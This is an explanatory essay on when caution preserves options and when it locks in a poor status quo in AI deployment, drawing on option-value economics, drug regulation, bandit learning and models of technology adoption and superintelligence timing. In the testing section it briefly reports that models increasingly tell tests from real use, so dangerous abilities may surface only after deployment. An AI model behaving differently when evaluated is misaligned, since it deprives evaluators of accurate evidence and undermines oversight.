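# When caution keeps options open and when it locks in a bad status quo in AI deployment and exploration

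## Irreversible choices, learning and the incumbent policy

Decisions about artificial intelligence often involve a choice between a familiar practice and a new one whose effects nobody yet knows. Caution usually means keeping the familiar practice until there is more evidence. This can preserve the freedom to choose well later, but it can also leave a poor practice in place for years because nobody finds out that a better one was available.

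Suppose a laboratory could use an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to check changes to its software. Engineers do this now. They stop most serious faults before customers encounter them, but they have too many changes to read closely, so they skim many of them. The laboratory can give the agent the job at once, wait until research shows more about how such agents fail, or try the agent on a small share of the changes while the engineers continue to review everything. The case is invented, but a product announcement, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), describes much the same bottleneck at the company, which makes the Claude models. Code output per engineer there had grown by 200% in a year, and customers with the same problem told the company that many of their changes got only a skim. Anthropic now runs a team of reviewing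 agents on nearly every change to its own code.

Engineers interpret the status quo as the **incumbent policy**, which is what people do now and will keep doing unless someone changes it. For a learning agent, it is the known baseline the agent can always fall back on. An incumbent policy may not be good, and people may never have chosen it.

The laboratory can go wrong in two ways. **Acting too soon** means committing to a change that it would have rejected with later information, as when it disbands its reviewers and then discovers that the agent misses a whole class of security flaw. **Holding back too long** means keeping the incumbent policy when a better one is available, until the better one is lost or long delayed. The laboratory makes this second error if it leaves the agent unused for three years when the agent would have caught the faults that the skimming let through, but not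 if it waits two weeks to check the agent's licence.

Acting too soon matters most when the action is hard to reverse. An **irreversible action** removes later choices for a long time, or makes them very hard to recover. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, points out that irreversibility is a matter of degree. If farmers clear an ancient forest, another can grow on the same land and may even look like the old one, but its ecology will differ. The laboratory's decisions also vary in how reversible they are. If it switches the agent on, it can easily switch it off the same afternoon. Disbanding the reviewers is harder to reverse, because the laboratory can hire again but the new people will not know the code. If the agent lets through a fault that exposes customers' private data, the laboratory cannot make that data private again.

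**Lock-in** is a state in which a policy persists, whatever its merit, because leaving it has become impossible or very difficult, or has never been tested. Either using the agent or avoiding it can lead to lock-in. If a laboratory relies on the agent for long enough, it may end up with more code than any human team could review, and so have no practical way back. A laboratory that never tries the agent may keep its overworked engineers indefinitely, even though nothing prevents it from switching, because it has no evidence that would justify a change.

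### Why one error is easier to see

When the agent passes a change that exposes customers' data, the laboratory can trace the leak through that change to the agent and the manager who approved the agent. A leak that a tired engineer misses does the same damage, but people treat it as routine. Nobody counts it as a leak the agent might have prevented, because nobody observed what the agent would have done.

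This is a long-standing complaint about drug regulation. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a polemical page by critics of the agency, argues that reporters can identify the victims of a harmful drug and interview their families, while patients who die because a drug was withheld seldom learn that it existed. Complaints, penalties and medical review therefore tend to correct a bad approval but not a bad refusal. The page quotes Henry Miller, a physician who led the agency's review of synthetic human insulin in the early 1980s. Miller's team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor argued,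 "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

Blame is only part of the explanation. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, observe that many people, and many regulations, also treat a death caused by a drug as worse in itself than a death the drug would have prevented. The two economists express this as a weight. Someone who counts a death from the drug one and a half times as heavily would just accept a treatment that saves 15 patients in 100 and kills 10, because 10 times 1.5 is 15. Someone who counts the deaths equally would accept any treatment that saves more people than it kills, which is the rule that Viscusi and Zeckhauser favour. (The usual statistical labels, type I and type II error, are best avoided here: the economists and the critics' page attach them the opposite way round.)

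A thoughtful person can decide, on moral grounds, to weigh harm people cause more heavily than harm they allow. That person still needs a fair count of both, and the count is skewed when only one kind of harm leaves records.

The imbalance is not inevitable, either. The same critics grant that organised, vocal AIDS patients made the harm of withholding drugs visible. At least 29 other countries had approved the cancer drug oxaliplatin before the United States did in 2002, so anyone who looked abroad could see what American patients were missing. A laboratory that holds back can likewise learn something by watching a rival that does not. Some harm from action is also hard to see. If engineers stop reviewing code, the loss of skill is hard to report because it happens slowly.

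### Exploration and exploitation

Statisticians and computer scientists study a simplified version of the same problem. **Exploitation** means choosing the option that looks best given current knowledge. **Exploration** means trying another option to learn about it, at the risk of a worse result in the meantime.

Suppose that 100 serious faults turn up in the laboratory's code each week and that the engineers catch 70 of them. The laboratory thinks the agent is equally likely to catch 85 or 50, and a week's use would settle which. The agent would catch 67.5 on average, slightly fewer than the engineers, so a laboratory with only one week to plan for should leave the engineers in place. With ten weeks to plan for, it should try the agent first. The engineers would catch 700 faults in that time, while one week with the agent, followed by nine weeks of whichever reviewer has proved better, would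 catch 765 on average. The trial week catches 2.5 fewer faults on average than the engineers would, but if the agent turns out to be good, the laboratory catches 15 more in every later week.

That calculation holds only if the laboratory can go back. If one of the faults missed in the trial week bankrupts it, the laboratory won't have the nine weeks to use what it learned.

The sum also assumes that the trial week reflects the agent's true ability. Suppose the agent really is the better reviewer but has an unlucky first week and catches only 60. The laboratory returns to its engineers, and because the agent sits idle, no new figures correct the false impression. A lucky first week misleads for less time, since a poor agent that starts well stays in use and its failures soon show. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, calls this asymmetry the hot stove effect,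 after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits down on a hot stove-lid will not sit on a cold one afterwards either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, argued that a person or an organisation can look averse to risk and resistant to change merely by repeating what has worked, because that habit is biased against options that at first seem worse than they are.

### Building, testing and deploying

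Going ahead with an AI system involves several decisions, which differ in what we can learn from them and how far we can undo them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a sequence of overlapping stages that runs from collecting data to monitoring a system already in use. Three activities matter here.

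Building a system means training a model on data, refining it, and connecting it to the tools and interfaces that make it usable. By building it, the developer learns whether a method works and what it costs. The developer can delete the system afterwards, but can't recover the money spent or make the staff forget how they built it.

Testing means running the system under controlled conditions. The laboratory could give its agent last year's code changes, whose faults have since been found, and count how many it finds. A wrong answer harms nobody, and the laboratory can repeat the test as often as it likes. Testing is the easiest step to undo, as long as the agent stays inside the test environment. However, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. They add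 that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up until later.

Deploying an AI system means making it available for its intended purpose, either inside the company that built it or to outside customers. Deployment shows how much people come to rely on the system, what attackers try, and what happens in situations that no tester anticipated. Similarly, the final trials before a drug's approval enrol between several hundred and 3,000 adults, and some of the drug's dangers appear only once doctors prescribe it widely. How far a developer can undo a deployment depends on its form. A company can switch off an agent that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) once it has published them, because anyone may have kept a copy.

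A limited trial falls between testing and deploying. Staff at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) were slow to answer public requests for government records, and the department is now trying out a system that reads the records and proposes which passages to black out. According to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, human analysts review and approve every suggestion. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the department's term for the technology.) Because the records are real, the pilot can reveal problems that a test on invented documents would miss, and the analysts can stop a mistake before it does harm. But what the department learns depends on how the analysts work. If they look only at the proposed deletions, they will notice needless ones but miss a private address that the system overlooked.

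### Who makes the choice

At the smallest scale, an AI agent choosing its next action can repeat a method that has worked before or try one that might work better. Some actions, such as deleting files, cannot be undone. Researchers who want such an agent to do little damage while it learns often give it an explicit incumbent policy. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies agents that learn from rewards and must never perform significantly worse than a known baseline while they look for something better.

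*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical business whose manager suspects that a different website would earn more, but who cannot afford to lose over 10% of current revenue at any point. The manager sees a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which a learning program cannot explore because of what it might lose, but must explore to do well in the long run. An AI laboratory faces the same problem when it decides what to train and what to release. It also decides, through training, how cautiously its agents will explore.

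Whether a government is acting or waiting depends on the policy it already has. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they intervene early and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Here acting means introducing a new rule, and the incumbent policy is to let developers carry on. In drug regulation the incumbent policy is the reverse, since a drug stays off the market until the regulator approves it. A halt to AI releases can therefore continue present practice for a laboratory that has released nothing, yet be a drastic change for a government that has never restricted anything. Either one can act too soon or hold back too long, but those descriptions only make sense once we specify whose incumbent policy we mean.

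AI developers face this dilemma too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for managing the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match skilled people at most mental work), acknowledges that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the possible harm is severe. It defers other risks until more is known about them, because Google DeepMind expects safety research to keep pace and leave time to respond.

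### Three positions

Some people favour keeping the incumbent policy while knowledge improves. A laboratory that has not yet deployed an agent can still do so later, and economists call the value of being able to learn before deciding quasi-option value. Others favour acting now, pointing to the harm the incumbent policy does every day and to opportunities that may not last. A third group favours limited trials, arguing that some things can be learned only through use (dependent learning) and that a small deployment can reveal them while a mistake is still tolerable.

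Much of the disagreement is over questions of fact. One is how completely, and how fast, anyone can withdraw an AI system once people rely on it. Another is whether useful information will arrive during a delay. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be cured. A third is whether pauses end, or whether reviewers find a reason to extend them each time. For learning agents, the corresponding question is whether a cautious agent ever gathers enough evidence to leave a poor baseline. A trial small enough to be safe may also be too small to teach much. If the laboratory lets its agent review one change in fifty, the agent may take a long time to encounter the rare fault that matters most.

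## The case for waiting: the Arrow-Fisher-Henry argument

The case for waiting comes from the economics of land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined projects whose environmental costs were still uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

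Economists often simplified the analysis of such projects. If they did not know what a forest would be worth in twenty years, they averaged the possible values and treated the result as certain. Henry proved that planners who do this choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. This method leaves out that planners will know more later, and that they can use that knowledge to choose again only if they have not already felled the forest.

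The argument depends on one choice being reversible and the other not. Fisher and Krutilla (1983) give the example of Yellowstone in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*. Congress could repeal the law that protects the park and let a company build geothermal power stations there. Once the stations had drawn off enough hot water, the geysers would stop, and no later law could restart them.

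Graham-Tomasi (1993) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the mere prospect of better research on tropical forests is a reason to conserve more of them today, even though the research may show that they are worth less than people now believe. If it does, the owners can still clear the land.

### The two-period model

In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) connected this idea to the value of information, a standard tool of decision theory. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a short derivation in Hanemann's notation. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of land, and cannot undo first-period development in the second. The laboratory with the code-reviewing agent faces a similar choice if deploying the agent is irreversible, as it might be once the experienced reviewers have left. Deploying the agent then corresponds to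 developing the land, and keeping the engineers to preserving it.

B₁(0) is the first-period benefit of holding back, and B₁(1) is the first-period benefit of going ahead. The planner knows both. The second-period benefits, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ), depend on an unknown fact θ, such as whether a forest plant contains a useful drug or whether the agent misses a whole class of security flaw. The planner does not yet know θ. E[ ] is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities.

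Suppose first that the planner will learn nothing about θ before the second period. The value of holding back is then

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{ E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)] }

because the planner can only pick whichever option is better on average. Now suppose that the planner will discover θ before choosing again. The value of holding back becomes

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[ max{ B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ) } ]

because the planner can pick whichever option is better in fact. The two formulas differ only in whether the planner takes the average before choosing or chooses before taking the average. A planner who goes ahead at once has no second choice to make, so learning changes nothing:

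V∗(1) = V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

V̂(0) can never be smaller than V∗(0). Whatever θ turns out to be, the better option in that situation is at least as good as the option that a planner without the information would have picked. An average of the best results therefore cannot fall below the best average result. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality.)

**Quasi-option value**, the gain from being able to learn before deciding, is the difference V̂(0) − V∗(0). Learning can raise the value of holding back but doesn't change the value of going ahead. In this model, the prospect of learning can therefore turn a decision to go ahead into a decision to wait, but never the reverse.

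### A deployment example

Suppose the laboratory would gain 10 in the first period by deploying its agent. In the second period, it would gain another 50 with probability 0.6 or lose 60 with probability 0.4. The laboratory cannot undo the deployment. The incumbent policy of keeping the engineers earns 0 in both periods.

Deploying now is worth 10 + (0.6 × 50) − (0.4 × 60) = 16. If the laboratory waits and learns nothing, it gives up the 10 and faces the same gamble a period later. It would still take the gamble, which is worth 6 on average rather than 0, so waiting is worth 6. On these figures the laboratory should deploy now.

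But if research will show before the second period which kind of agent the laboratory has, the laboratory can wait, then deploy the agent if it is good and keep the engineers if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 50, or 30. The quasi-option value is 30 − 6 = 24, which equals the expected loss the laboratory avoids (0.4 × 60). Waiting means giving up 10, so it beats deployment by 14.

If the immediate benefit is 30 instead of 10, deploying now is worth 36 and waiting is still worth 30. The quasi-option value is still 24, but the laboratory would have to give up 30 to keep it, so it should deploy despite the risk of an irreversible loss. When deployment has a positive average value in the second period, as it does here, the laboratory should deploy now only if the immediate benefit exceeds the quasi-option value.

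Fisher and Hanemann try the calculation on a partly real case. Botanists had found a perennial relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to breed corn that farmers need not replant every year, but developing the land where it grows would make their success much less likely. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25% chance that preserving the land brings any such benefit, and a 90% chance that developing it brings some benefit of its own. The expected future benefit is $3.111 billion a year from development and $0.763 billion from preservation. The quasi-option value is $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop the land only if the immediate gain is larger than that, whereas a planner who relied on averages would develop it for any immediate gain.

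These figures rest on invented probabilities, and there are few measurements from real decisions. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the cost of giving up a year's learning was more than three-quarters of what respondents would pay for the cleanup.

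### Freeman's objection

In 1984 Myrick Freeman published a version of the model in which quasi-option value sometimes seemed to be negative, which would mean that the prospect of learning can weaken the case for delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that Freeman had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation. Quasi-option value, V̂(0) − V∗(0), is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. The net benefit of preservation, V̂(0) − V̂(1), is the value of waiting minus the value of going ahead, and it can be negative. In the deployment example with an immediate benefit of 30, the net benefit is 30 − 36 = −6, while the quasi-option value is still 24.

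Arrow and Fisher's argument still allows some irreversible projects to go ahead. According to the 1985 note, they had said that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a project, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way." An irreversible project therefore needs larger benefits to justify its costs.

Arrow and Fisher thought of quasi-option value as a correction for planners who ignore learning. The correction can be applied as a tax on development equal to the quasi-option value. With an immediate benefit of 10, a laboratory that ignores learning compares 16 for deploying with 6 for waiting. A tax of 24 lowers the 16 to −8, so waiting is better by the correct margin of 14. With an immediate benefit of 30, the tax lowers the value of deploying from 36 to 12, and deploying is still better by the correct margin of 6.

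A laboratory that has already included the value of learning in its estimate of waiting should not add it again. If it correctly values waiting at 30 and then adds 24 for "keeping options open", it will conclude that waiting is worth 54 and refuse a deployment worth 36. Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman's earlier warning that quasi-option value is a result of a well-structured analysis, not something to estimate separately and add to it.

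### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck apply a similar concept to business investment. They compare an opportunity to invest with a call option, a contract that lets its holder choose whether to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that builds a factory today uses up its option, so the option's value is part of the factory's cost.

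Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck option value are equivalent, because being able to postpone an investment is useful only if the firm will learn something in the meantime, and the information is useful only if the firm can postpone. Later authors found that this equivalence holds only in special cases. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that quasi-option value measures how much learning adds for someone who waits, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures how much better off a decision-maker is when free to choose the timing than when offered the investment now or never.

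In the first version of the deployment example, a laboratory that is free to wait can get 30. If it had to deploy now or never, it would deploy and get 16. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, 14, while the quasi-option value is 24. When the immediate benefit is 30, the laboratory deploys at once whether or not it can wait, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.

Mixing up the two can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose that the immediate benefit is 20. Deploying now is then worth 26 in total and waiting is worth 30, so the laboratory should wait. But if it compared the 26 with only the quasi-option value of 24, it might deploy. That comparison leaves out what Traeger calls the simple option value, the value of being able to deploy later even without new information, which is 6 here. Traeger's rule is to act now only if the total value of acting, compared with never acting, exceeds the sum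 of the quasi-option value and the simple option value.

| Immediate benefit | Deploy now | Wait without learning | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 6 | 30 | 24 | 14 | Wait |
| 20 | 26 | 6 | 30 | 24 | 4 | Wait |
| 30 | 36 | 6 | 30 | 24 | 0 | Deploy |

Traeger considers the Dixit-Pindyck value the simpler guide to action, because a positive value always means that one should wait. A value of zero can mean either that one should act now or that the project is never worth doing. The quasi-option value is more useful for working out how much of the case for waiting comes from learning.

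Whether to wait also depends on how patient the decision-maker is. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and then pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Waiting to find out the payoff is worthwhile only if the decision-maker values a benefit one period from now at more than two-thirds of the same benefit today.

### What the result depends on

The planner in the model cares only about the average result, and waiting is better because it improves that average, so the argument does not depend on risk aversion. An older idea, also called option value, did. Fisher and Krutilla note that this older value could be negative, since preservation has risks of its own, such as flooding in a valley without a dam. The Arrow-Fisher-Henry argument applies even to a laboratory that is happy to gamble, which could dismiss the older one.

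The quality of the information matters much more. The example assumes that research is free and always right. With an immediate benefit of 10, waiting would still be better if the research cost anything less than 14. If the research is free but correctly identifies good and bad agents only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 19.2, still more than the 16 from deploying now. At 70% accuracy, waiting is worth only 13.8, so the laboratory should deploy. The break-even point is about 74%, which would be hard to reach if tests before deployment predict real use as poorly as Bengio and colleagues report.

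The argument also assumes that information arrives whether or not the planner goes ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this **independent learning** and argue that it is the usual case in conservation, where biologists learn about a plant's medicinal properties by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. Some facts can be learned only through use, and Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for at least some development. The model also assumes that the planner can always reverse a decision to wait, although caution can do irreversible harm too.

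Finally, the proof assumes that the planner develops everything or nothing. Fisher and Hanemann get this by assuming that benefits rise or fall in proportion to the amount developed, which always makes one extreme the best choice. When the planner can choose any level in between, quasi-option value is still never negative, but the prospect of learning no longer guarantees less development now. Fisher and Krutilla, who credit Hanemann with showing this in 1982, add that the guarantee still holds if the land divides into separate plots whose benefits do not affect one another, but they admit that this is not very plausible.

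The result can fail, as in this invented example. A company can hand none, half or all of its work to AI agents, and it cannot take back any work it hands over. Two situations are equally likely, and the company will find out which it is in before the second period. In one, a mixture works best, with second-period earnings of 10 for no automation, 12 for half and 0 for full. In the other, people and agents cannot work together, so the earnings are 10 for no automation, 0 for half and 12 for full. In the first period, half automation earns 1 and full automation earns 2.

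If the company expects to learn nothing, its best choice is to automate none of its work, which is worth 10. Automating half of the work now is worth 7, and automating all of it is worth 8. If the company expects to learn, automating nothing now is worth 12, but automating half is worth 13. Expecting to learn therefore leads the company to take an irreversible step that it would otherwise avoid. The step makes sense because, after automating half of the work, the company can still move to either of the arrangements it might eventually want.

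Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that such exceptions are rare. They find that the result can hold without conditions that earlier economists had thought necessary, though they accept two exceptions. In one, benefits fall and then rise again as the scale of the action increases, as in the second of the company's two situations. They think this is unusual in economic problems. It may be less unusual in organisations, where a half-finished changeover is often worse than either the old system or the new one.

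The other exception concerns people who want steady results in every period. Someone dividing their savings over three periods may expect to learn, after the first, how well their investments will do. That knowledge will help them plan the last two periods better, so if they strongly prefer an even standard of living, they will spend some of the expected gain in the first period. This leaves them with less savings and therefore less flexibility later. Simulations by Narain and colleagues suggest that this preference for evenness, not risk aversion, causes the effect.

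### Gradual adoption of a transformative technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, a planner chooses a technology for each sector of the economy and can revisit those choices at any moment, rather than making a single choice. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may also lead to a disaster, defined as the discovery that it does widespread harm, for instance through disinformation or cyberattacks. Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will ever come.

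If the damage does come, it affects every sector using the new technology. It is greater in some sectors than in others, and it grows with the technology's capabilities. The planner would then like to return every sector to the old technology, but each sector that has switched has some probability of being stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as an example, because once pupils use language models it may be impossible to stop them, even if the models prove to harm learning.

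The planner should switch a sector when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is the product of four things:

- the current probability that a disaster will ever come
- the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming
- the probability that the sector could not switch back
- the value of the future output lost and damage suffered in a sector that is stuck

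Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe, because such a year is more likely if no disaster is coming than if one is. Acemoglu and Lensman call this "no news is good news". If μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) for as long as no disaster happens.

Gradual adoption is best because switching every sector at once would leave many of them stuck if the disaster happened. The planner starts with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and adds those where it would be greater as confidence grows. Adoption speeds up over time, even though each year without a disaster lowers μ by less than the year before. The expected loss is proportional to μ, so when μ halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much potential damage in the next sector.

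To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, that it would take 20 years to arrive on average, and that half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Full adoption then takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. Putting these numbers into their adoption rule gives the path in between:

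| Years without a disaster | Probability that one will ever come | Sectors switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

When the new technology improves faster, it soon outperforms the old one, so adoption begins after about 9 years instead of 18. The planner should still adopt it more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and the damage keeps growing in any sector that is stuck with it. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little. Both effects depend on the assumptions that harm grows in proportion to capability and that, after a disaster, the harm in each sector is at least as large as its output. If output still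 exceeded harm in some sectors, faster growth could justify faster adoption.

The result depends heavily on how easily sectors can switch back. If a tenth of sectors, rather than half, would be unable to do so, then under the same rule with 2.6% growth, 78% of sectors use the technology after 20 years instead of 40, and full adoption takes about 22 years. Acemoglu and Lensman say there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the right values, so the adoption times in their example are not forecasts.

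Acemoglu and Lensman also argue that companies left to themselves will usually adopt too early, because each company counts only the damage it would bear itself. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to adopt when they should be among the last. A tax that differed by sector could correct this, but a regulator would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each sector. As a cruder alternative, they propose barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting until a set date and letting the less dangerous ones choose freely.

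Acemoglu and Lensman, like Arrow, Fisher and Henry, assume that learning does not depend on use, so the disaster is equally likely to come to light however many sectors have switched to the technology. They assume this mostly for simplicity, but also argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere. In their slower example, no sector uses the technology for the first 18 years, yet the probability of a disaster still falls from 20% to about 9%. That fall is reasonable if researchers are studying the technology in the meantime or other countries are using it. If the harm could appear only through use, 18 years without use would be no evidence of safety, and the planner would be no closer to adopting the technology than at the start.

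## The case against waiting: caution has irreversible costs too

In the Arrow-Fisher-Henry model, a planner who holds back can always go ahead later, but some effects of delay cannot be undone. Patients die before a drug reaches them, and a research team with nothing to do breaks up. If holding back also removes later choices, the value of keeping options open is a reason to go ahead as well as a reason to wait.

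Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, asked how large a policy should be at the start if policymakers may be unable to change its scale later. They should start smaller than they otherwise would if they may be unable to reduce it, and larger if they may be unable to increase it. If they may be unable to do either, irreversibility can favor a smaller or a larger start. In each case, it affects the first decision whenever policymakers might later want a change they cannot make.

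In the earlier deployment example, deploying the agent brings an immediate benefit of 10 and later either a gain of 50 or a loss of 60, and research reveals which before the second decision. Suppose now that the laboratory can switch the agent off at any time, but its supplier is accepting customers only this year. Deploying is worth 10 + (0.6 × 50) = 40, because the laboratory will drop the agent if it proves bad. Holding back is worth 0. Without the prospect of learning, deploying would be worth only 16, so learning adds 24. This is the same quasi-option value as before, but it now favours deployment. Even if the agent lost 20 in the first period instead of gaining 10, the laboratory should deploy it, because the chance to continue is worth 30.

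Most decisions fall between these extremes. Let q be the probability that the laboratory cannot withdraw the agent after deploying it, and s the probability that the opportunity disappears if the laboratory waits. Deploying is then worth 40 − 24q, and waiting is worth 30(1 − s), so the laboratory should deploy if

24q < 10 + 30s

If the opportunity is certain to last, the laboratory should deploy only if q is below about 42%. A 20% chance of losing the opportunity raises the limit to about 67%. A laboratory that asks only whether it can undo a deployment will therefore wait too often.

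### Sunk costs and lasting damage

Economists have studied this conflict most closely in climate policy. Robert Pindyck, in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), described two irreversibilities that favor opposite choices. A government that orders deep cuts in emissions makes companies pay for equipment they cannot resell if warming turns out to be mild, and this sunk cost is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so waiting allows damage that a stricter policy cannot later repair. The damage avoided by early action, which Pindyck called a sunk benefit, is a reason to act.

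The two need not be equally strong. Charles Kolstad argued in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996) that excess emissions today restrict later choices only if people will eventually want to emit less than zero. Otherwise, they can make up for the excess by cutting emissions further in later years. Companies with unwanted equipment are restricted immediately, because they want their money back and cannot get it. This fits Viscusi's condition that an irreversible step matters to the extent that someone may want to reverse it.

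Economists still disagree about which kind of irreversibility usually matters more. Charles Sims and David Finnoff, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* (2016), found that the economic irreversibility often dominates, which favours waiting. Anthony Fisher and Urvashi Narain found the opposite in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (2003), where the persistence of greenhouse gases had the stronger effect. Since two careful models of the same problem gave opposite results, showing that one option is irreversible isn't enough to settle a question about AI. The answer also depends on how long the damage lasts, how much of the cost is recoverable, and how likely people are to change their minds.

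### Precaution and attachment to the status quo

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar point against the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. He argued that the strong form of the principle offers no guidance because it rules out every option, including doing nothing. Under it, a regulator could neither approve a new drug nor withhold it.

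Limiting the precautionary principle to irreversible harm does not remove the difficulty. Sunstein explained in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that resources spent on preventing one permanent loss often cannot be recovered, and that spending them can cause other permanent losses. He still supports paying something extra to preserve flexibility when a possible loss is both large and permanent, as long as policymakers look for irreversible losses on both sides.

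People may also prefer the current policy because they are used to it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity is claiming that no other level is much better than the present one, and should be able to explain why. For example, if an AI agent reviews 20% of a laboratory's code changes, a manager who objects both to raising the share to 30% and to lowering it to 10% needs some reason to think that 20% is right.

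There may be a good reason. The staff may have organised their work around the present share, or the laboratory may find it much harder to reduce the agent's role than to expand it. The test does not show that a change would be an improvement, and it does not count against waiting for information that will soon arrive.

Bostrom and Ord added a second version to account for the drawbacks of changing over. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the chemical disappears, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless someone puts the chemical back. Few people would want to put it back. Those who wouldn't, but who oppose raising intelligence directly, may be objecting to change itself rather than to the result.

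### Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies this reasoning to the decision whether to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Some writers want to ban its development because it might kill everyone. Bostrom replies that the status quo is deadly too, since about 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette.

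The analysis takes a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective would also count future generations, whose existence may depend on the decision. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work, along with questions such as whether digital minds have moral status.

The simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Average remaining life would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

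(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%.

A more realistic decision-maker can also launch later, after more safety research. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, m₀ the present death rate (1/40 a year) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year). If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the continuous rate of improvement is r = −ln(1 − g). The delay that gives the longest average life is

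t\* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or no delay at all if the formula gives a negative number.

The formula compares the risk of dying in the launch with the risk of dying while waiting for it. Suppose that the launch risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year. The first year of waiting cuts that risk by 5 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the wait adds only about 1.25 points to the chance of dying. Waiting remains worthwhile until the launch risk falls to about 19%, which takes 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20%, the first year's gain and loss are almost equal, and the best delay is only 8 months.

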